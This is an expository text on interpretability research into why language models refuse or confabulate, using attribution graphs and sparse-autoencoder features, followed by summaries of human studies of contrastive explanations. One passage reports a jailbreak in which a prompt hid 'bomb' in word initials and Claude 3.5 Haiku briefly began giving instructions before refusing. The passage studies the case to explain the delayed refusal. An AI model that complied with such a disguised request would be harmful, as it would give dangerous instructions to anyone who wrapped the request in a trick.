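### Recognising a name

A language model's decision to answer a question can also depend on a missing signal. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied how Google's Gemma 2 models respond to questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They used sparse autoencoders, which express a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

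Some features were active almost only for names the model could recall facts about, such as LeBron James. Others were active for unfamiliar names, such as the made-up player Wilson Brown. Strengthening an unfamiliar-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline almost every question in a sample about unknown entities, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Strengthening a familiar-name feature could make the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown.

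The unfamiliar-name features also weakened the attention of heads that normally fetch facts about a name. An explanation that listed only the support for a correct answer would include the facts those heads fetched, but not the absence of a signal that would have stopped them.

### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic described a similar mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers found it with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps that led from a prompt to one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method.

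To draw one, the researchers first train a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, built from features that are easier to interpret than neurons. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had up to 30 million features, of which perhaps a hundred are active at any one token. For a given prompt, they hold the model's attention fixed and add correction terms so that the substitute's output exactly matches the original's. The effect of feature $s$ on a later feature or logit $t$ is then

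$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. These effects add up to the total input of $t$. Finally, the researchers prune the graph, typically removing about nine tenths of its features and other nodes at the cost of about a fifth of the behaviour it explains.

The graphs can include negative effects as well as positive ones, but the formula has the same gap as the attribution of our wolf picture. An inactive feature has an activation of 0, so all its effects are 0 and it doesn't appear in the graph. The graph can therefore show one feature partly suppressing another, but if the suppression is complete, both the suppressed feature and the effect that suppressed it are missing.

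### The refusal that is on by default

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin, an unknown name, plays. It responded with an apology that it couldn't find a record of him. Sport-related features favoured naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. These "can't answer" features seem to be active by default whenever a person asks the assistant a question.

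When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan instead, the model answered "Basketball". Features for familiar names and known answers inhibited the "can't answer" features, leaving them weak or inactive. An ordinary list of what supported "Basketball" would include what the model knows about Jordan but would not explain why the model answered instead of apologizing.

To test this account, the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport. When they inhibited those features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes answered with a word that suggested uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical". Other results fit the account less well. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan, and the interventions often had to be far stronger than the features' natural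 activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

The same circuit can fail. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the familiar-name and known-answer features were weakly active, apparently in response to his name, and they inhibited the refusal although the model lacked the answer. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The wrong title was a reasonable guess based on the model's information about his field, so the evidence supporting it would look much like the evidence for a correct answer.

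### Finding what stayed off

Naming a foil doesn't solve the problem of inactive features. We could ask why the model said "Basketball" rather than beginning an apology, and trace the difference between the two logits. The inactive "can't answer" features would contribute nothing to either logit, so the explanation could show that the apology had little support, but not what had removed that support.

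Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect it matters, but searching through tens of millions of inactive features is much harder. In the refusal study, the team compared pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and examined features that were active in at least one of the two. The comparison that revealed the suppression was therefore between inputs. The team expects such pairs to be important in many studies, and also suggests looking for features that would become active if one other feature were removed.

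The gap is a practical problem when someone wants to know why a model failed to refuse. In another of Anthropic's examples, a prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words and asked how to make one. Claude 3.5 Haiku spelled out the word and began to comply, then refused in its next sentence. The graph for the first sentence showed ordinary processes such as copying and grammar, but not why the refusal hadn't started.

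The researchers had to guess which feature was missing. They suspected that the model had not yet combined "bomb" with the request for instructions. When they strongly activated a feature for making a bomb as soon as the model spelled "bomb", the model could refuse immediately.

### What later work has repaired

Attribution graphs also didn't originally show why an attention head attended to a particular position. Because they hold attention fixed, they showed only what information the head moved. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) largely filled this gap. A head's attention score for two positions depends on the activity at both, so the paper divides the score among pairs of features, one from each position. It also calculates how much each head contributed to each connection in the graph.

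In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some attention heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits (match heads) and others when it doesn't (mismatch heads). In the yellow prompt, the combination of "yellow" and "banana" raised the match heads' attention scores and lowered the mismatch heads' scores. Replacing some of the "yellow" signal with "red" moved attention from the match heads to the mismatch heads and changed the answer to "No". So the "Yes" depended partly on the mismatch heads not attending strongly to "banana". The researchers noticed the two groups by comparing the yellow and red prompts.

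This method includes negative contributions, but Kamath and colleagues write that they have no automatic way to find the inhibitory effects that matter, so someone still has to look for them by hand. A head's attention to one position also depends on its scores for all the others, because its attention weights must sum to a fixed total. The method also doesn't solve the problem of inactive features, since a pair contributes nothing if either feature is off.

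Work on attention has continued in 2026. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) introduced ACC++, a circuit-tracing method that addresses why each attention head attends where it does. The research group OpenMOSS added interpretable attention parts to Anthropic's graphs, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, now produces such graphs for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. These tools make it easier to see why a head attended to a word, but finding which inactive feature would have changed the answer is a separate problem.

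### When answering is the default

Some models do not seem to refuse by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model answered 235 correctly, answered 402 wrongly and declined 147, all of which were about events after its training data ended.

A search through 32,768 features found several linked to refusing. One was active for every refusal and for 49 percent of the wrong answers. Strengthening it made the model start with a typical refusal word on all 30 wrongly answered questions tested. The search found no comparable feature for wrong answers, only features for things like topic and phrasing. Kazei concludes that this model attempts an answer by default and needs a signal to decline, the reverse of what Anthropic found in Claude.

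The evidence comes from only one dictionary of features at one layer, and the dictionary captured only about half of the variation in the model's activity, so a feature that marks wrong answers could exist elsewhere. A refusal-like opening also did not always lead to a refusal. When Kazei pushed the model towards refusal in a related experiment, nearly all of the wrongly answered questions got such an opening, but only about 30 percent of the responses ended as refusals.

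Kazei suspects that training after the initial text-prediction stage determines a model's default. Llama 3.2 3B, which declined 97.5 percent of the recent questions it couldn't answer correctly, appears closer to Claude. But that comparison is based on how often the model refuses, and a model could refuse often with either default.

If Kazei is right, different models invent answers rather than decline for different reasons. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a familiar name can switch off a refusal that was already active. In Qwen3-1.7B, the refusal may never have started, so a search for what suppressed it could find nothing. The invented answers and the lists of what supported them might look alike in both models. But preventing these answers would require more reliable name recognition in Claude, and teaching Qwen to detect that it lacks an answer.

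## Studies of people who receive explanations

Tests on a model can show whether an explanation matches what the model computes, but finding out whether it helps readers requires experiments with people. These experiments measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether readers prefer the explanation, whether it makes them trust the system, and whether it helps them predict the system's output or make better decisions. These outcomes don't always improve together. For example, a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer may increase trust and lead to worse decisions.

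### Predicting what a model chose

Yin and Neubig asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had rated more likely as the next word of a sentence. The 20 word pairs included "herself" and "himself", and "black" and "green". Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten pairs, which gave 4,000 guesses. For each pair, students saw either no explanation or one of four kinds of map showing which earlier words had mattered. GPT-2 had picked the right word in half of the sentences, so the students couldn't succeed just by knowing English.

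| Explanation | Correct guesses | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient × input, ordinary | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, ordinary | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 64.9% |

The contrastive maps raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, or 12 to 13 more correct guesses out of 800. After adjustment for differences between students and between word pairs, the gain was borderline significant (p = 0.050). With erasure, the students rated the contrastive maps useful far more often than the ordinary ones, but predicted GPT-2's output only slightly better with them.

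The task also favoured contrastive maps, because the students chose between the same two words that the maps compared, not from the whole vocabulary. When GPT-2 was wrong, the students correctly guessed its prediction only 52 percent of the time with either contrastive map, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance.

### Learning a skill and making a decision

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested whether people learn more when an explanation addresses the mistake they are likely to make. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommended pilates for her. A one-sided explanation listed the ways pilates suited her. In the contrastive explanation, the AI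 said that many people would choose resistance training, which might build muscle better, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

The researchers chose such foils with a second model, trained on laypeople's choices to predict the most likely wrong answer. They simulated the AI so that its advice was right in 71.4 percent of cases. The 628 participants made 5 choices alone, 14 with whatever help their group received, and then 5 more alone. The table shows their scores on the last 5, adjusted for their scores on the first 5, and how often they followed the AI when it was wrong.

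| Help received | Later score without help | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 47% | 58% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrastive, person's own answer as foil | 43% | 59% |

People who had seen predicted foils scored 8 points higher than those who had seen one-sided explanations, a small to moderate effect (d = 0.35, p = 0.02). While they had the AI's help, they chose correctly 56 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from the one-sided group's 58 percent.

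Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the comparison didn't protect people from bad advice because the foil was an even worse choice whenever the AI was wrong, which made the AI's suggestion look good. They also cite a fact-checking experiment in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when explanations gave evidence both for and against a claim. The exercise explanations could include a point in the foil's favor, but they always supported the AI's choice.

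The experiment can't fully separate the effect of contrast from the effect of extra information. The predicted foil was always a wrong answer, so the contrastive explanation included information about a common mistake that the one-sided explanation left out. Explanations with random foils had the same format but led to a score close to that of the one-sided explanations, which suggests that the choice of foil mattered. However, the difference between predicted and random foils was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

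How competent participants felt did not correlate with how much they learned. Their sense of connection to the AI, which included trust, correlated weakly with how often they followed its wrong advice (r = 0.22).

### Trust and preference

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) studied software agents that choose actions using explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. A full explanation lists everything relevant to an action, while a contrastive one includes only what is relevant to choosing between that action and an alternative (the foil). In one example, an agent picks up its own staff card on the way to get coffee from the office kitchen. The full explanation has six parts. The answer to "why not borrow a colleague's card?" has two: the agent's own card was available, and the agent preferred to use it. In a computer test with 1,000 randomly generated agents, the length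 of contrastive explanations stayed about the same as full explanations grew beyond ten parts.

Winikoff then showed people three scenarios with a pancake-making robot and three with a search-and-rescue drone. Each person received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Winikoff analysed 104 of 161 responses after removing people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones (p = 0.009). For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17 (p = 0.042).

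Other results were weaker. Contrastive explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding in only one of the six scenarios. If the six tests were independent, at least one such result would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. In two scenarios, contrastive explanations made people more confident that the system had acted correctly. When Winikoff showed everyone both kinds of explanation, people preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios, preferred the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two.

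Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Contrastive explanations may therefore do better partly because they avoid the harm done by long ones. Winikoff also cites an earlier study of self-driving vehicles in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding but did help people decide who was responsible for a collision or near miss.

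Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, found no general preference for contrast among a larger group of 698 people in the United States, surveyed in 2022. Each person read about one automated decision, such as a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation, and ranked six explanations of it. Overall, people ranked a complete list of causes first for trust, usefulness, understandability and general preference. The main exception was a refused loan, for which they favoured explanations of what would have led to approval or comparisons with a successful applicant. These explanations contrasted different inputs, so the survey provides less evidence about comparisons between outputs for the same input.

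Trust is useful only if it depends on whether the system is right. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies of visual explanations, each with 50 people. In one, participants saw a bird photograph and a Grad-CAM heatmap and judged whether the classifier had identified the species correctly. They believed 72.4 percent of the correct predictions and 67.2 percent of the wrong ones, so people with heatmaps could hardly tell the two apart. The study can't show how much the heatmaps increased belief, because every participant saw explanations.

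In another task, participants saw heatmaps for four possible species side by side and had to pick the correct one. They chose correctly 71.2 percent of the time when the classifier was right, but 26.4 percent of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Seeing heatmaps for the competing species was therefore not enough to help people correct the classifier. Kim and colleagues did not test a map of the difference between two species' scores, which might have been easier to use.

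### When the foil answers another question

A contrastive explanation can fail because it uses a foil that the reader didn't have in mind. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compares this with tossing the pancake in the air. It omits that the pancake was ready to flip, because that was true of both methods. Someone who wondered why the robot didn't wait would learn nothing from it. People preferred the full explanation in this scenario, and Winikoff thinks the mismatched foil is a plausible reason, though the experiment didn't test this.

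In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how people infer a question's unstated foil, the alternative it contrasts with what happened. "Why did Sally open the window?" could be about why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, or why she, and not somebody else, opened it. They gave 200 people 15 short stories. One group chose the foil they thought the questioner meant, and three other groups judged the same alternatives in different ways. The choice of foil correlated most strongly with what people thought could have happened instead (r = 0.82), and less strongly with how similar an alternative was to the actual event (0.62) or what people had expected before they knew the outcome (0.58).

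A method that uses the classifier's runner-up as the foil may therefore miss what surprised the person. Language models don't reliably infer the intended foil either. With three options per story, Llama-3.1-70B matched people's most common choice in 12 of the 15 stories, GPT-5.2 in 10, and two smaller models in 5 and 6, where random picking would match about 5. None of the stories involved an explanation of a model's decision, so the study shows how mismatches can arise but not how often they do in practice.

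Asking people for their foil didn't clearly help in the exercise experiment. People whose own answer served as the foil did not learn significantly more than those who received one-sided explanations. They also felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw a predicted foil before deciding, perhaps because the AI seemed to be criticising them.

In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) found that four experienced ship's officers valued comparisons between routes when several vessels were nearby, but that the comparisons could add to their workload.

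### Accurate explanations that readers cannot use

Making an explanation more faithful doesn't guarantee that people will understand it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated AI that sorted wavy curves into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap highlighted that stretch, but for some participants the researchers shifted the highlighting so that it covered only part of it. The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

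| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The heatmaps' accuracy mattered, since people shown badly misplaced ones did little better than chance. But even with perfect heatmaps, many participants stayed near 50 percent, and only 14 of 51 could say what pattern the AI used. The heatmap marked the relevant area without identifying the pattern in it. The experiment did not include contrastive explanations, so we don't know whether naming the other class would have helped.

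*HIVE* reports a similar failure with a real classifier. BagNet makes a heatmap for each class, adds up the values in each map and chooses the class with the highest total, so the maps are part of the decision process. Participants saw the maps for four bird species and had to say which one the classifier had chosen, which only required finding the map with the most red. They were correct 50.4 percent of the time when BagNet was right and 30.0 percent when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that the maps for the leading classes look too similar to the human eye. A small difference between totals can decide the classification even if people can't see it in the maps.

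### Why success with readers does not show faithfulness

People can like an explanation because it agrees with what they already believe. In Ahn and Alikhani's survey, 135 people justified their rankings by citing particular features, and some were confident that income or employment must have decided the loan. These people would presumably have liked an explanation based on income even if the lender's model had ignored it. Trust is also a weak test of an explanation's accuracy, because an explanation can be convincing whether or not it describes the model's computation.

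Predicting a model's output is a stricter test, but people can predict correctly for the wrong reasons. Baer and colleagues found that some participants predicted the AI's answers accurately but then described the wrong pattern. An explanation could also help people predict by hinting at the answer. If a map's colours depended only on which word GPT-2 had chosen, students could learn which colours went with each word and guess perfectly without finding out anything about how GPT-2 chose.

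Better decisions don't require a faithful explanation either, as the exercise experiment shows. GPT-4 wrote the one-sided explanations from a description of the person, a list of the relevant factors and the recommended exercise, without seeing the scores behind the recommendation. The contrastive explanations used scores based on an expert's judgements, even when the researchers deliberately made the AI wrong by taking its recommendation from the model of laypeople's choices. In those cases, the explanation gave reasons that had not produced the recommendation. Participants could still learn from it that pilates improves flexibility, because that is true however the AI reached its answer.
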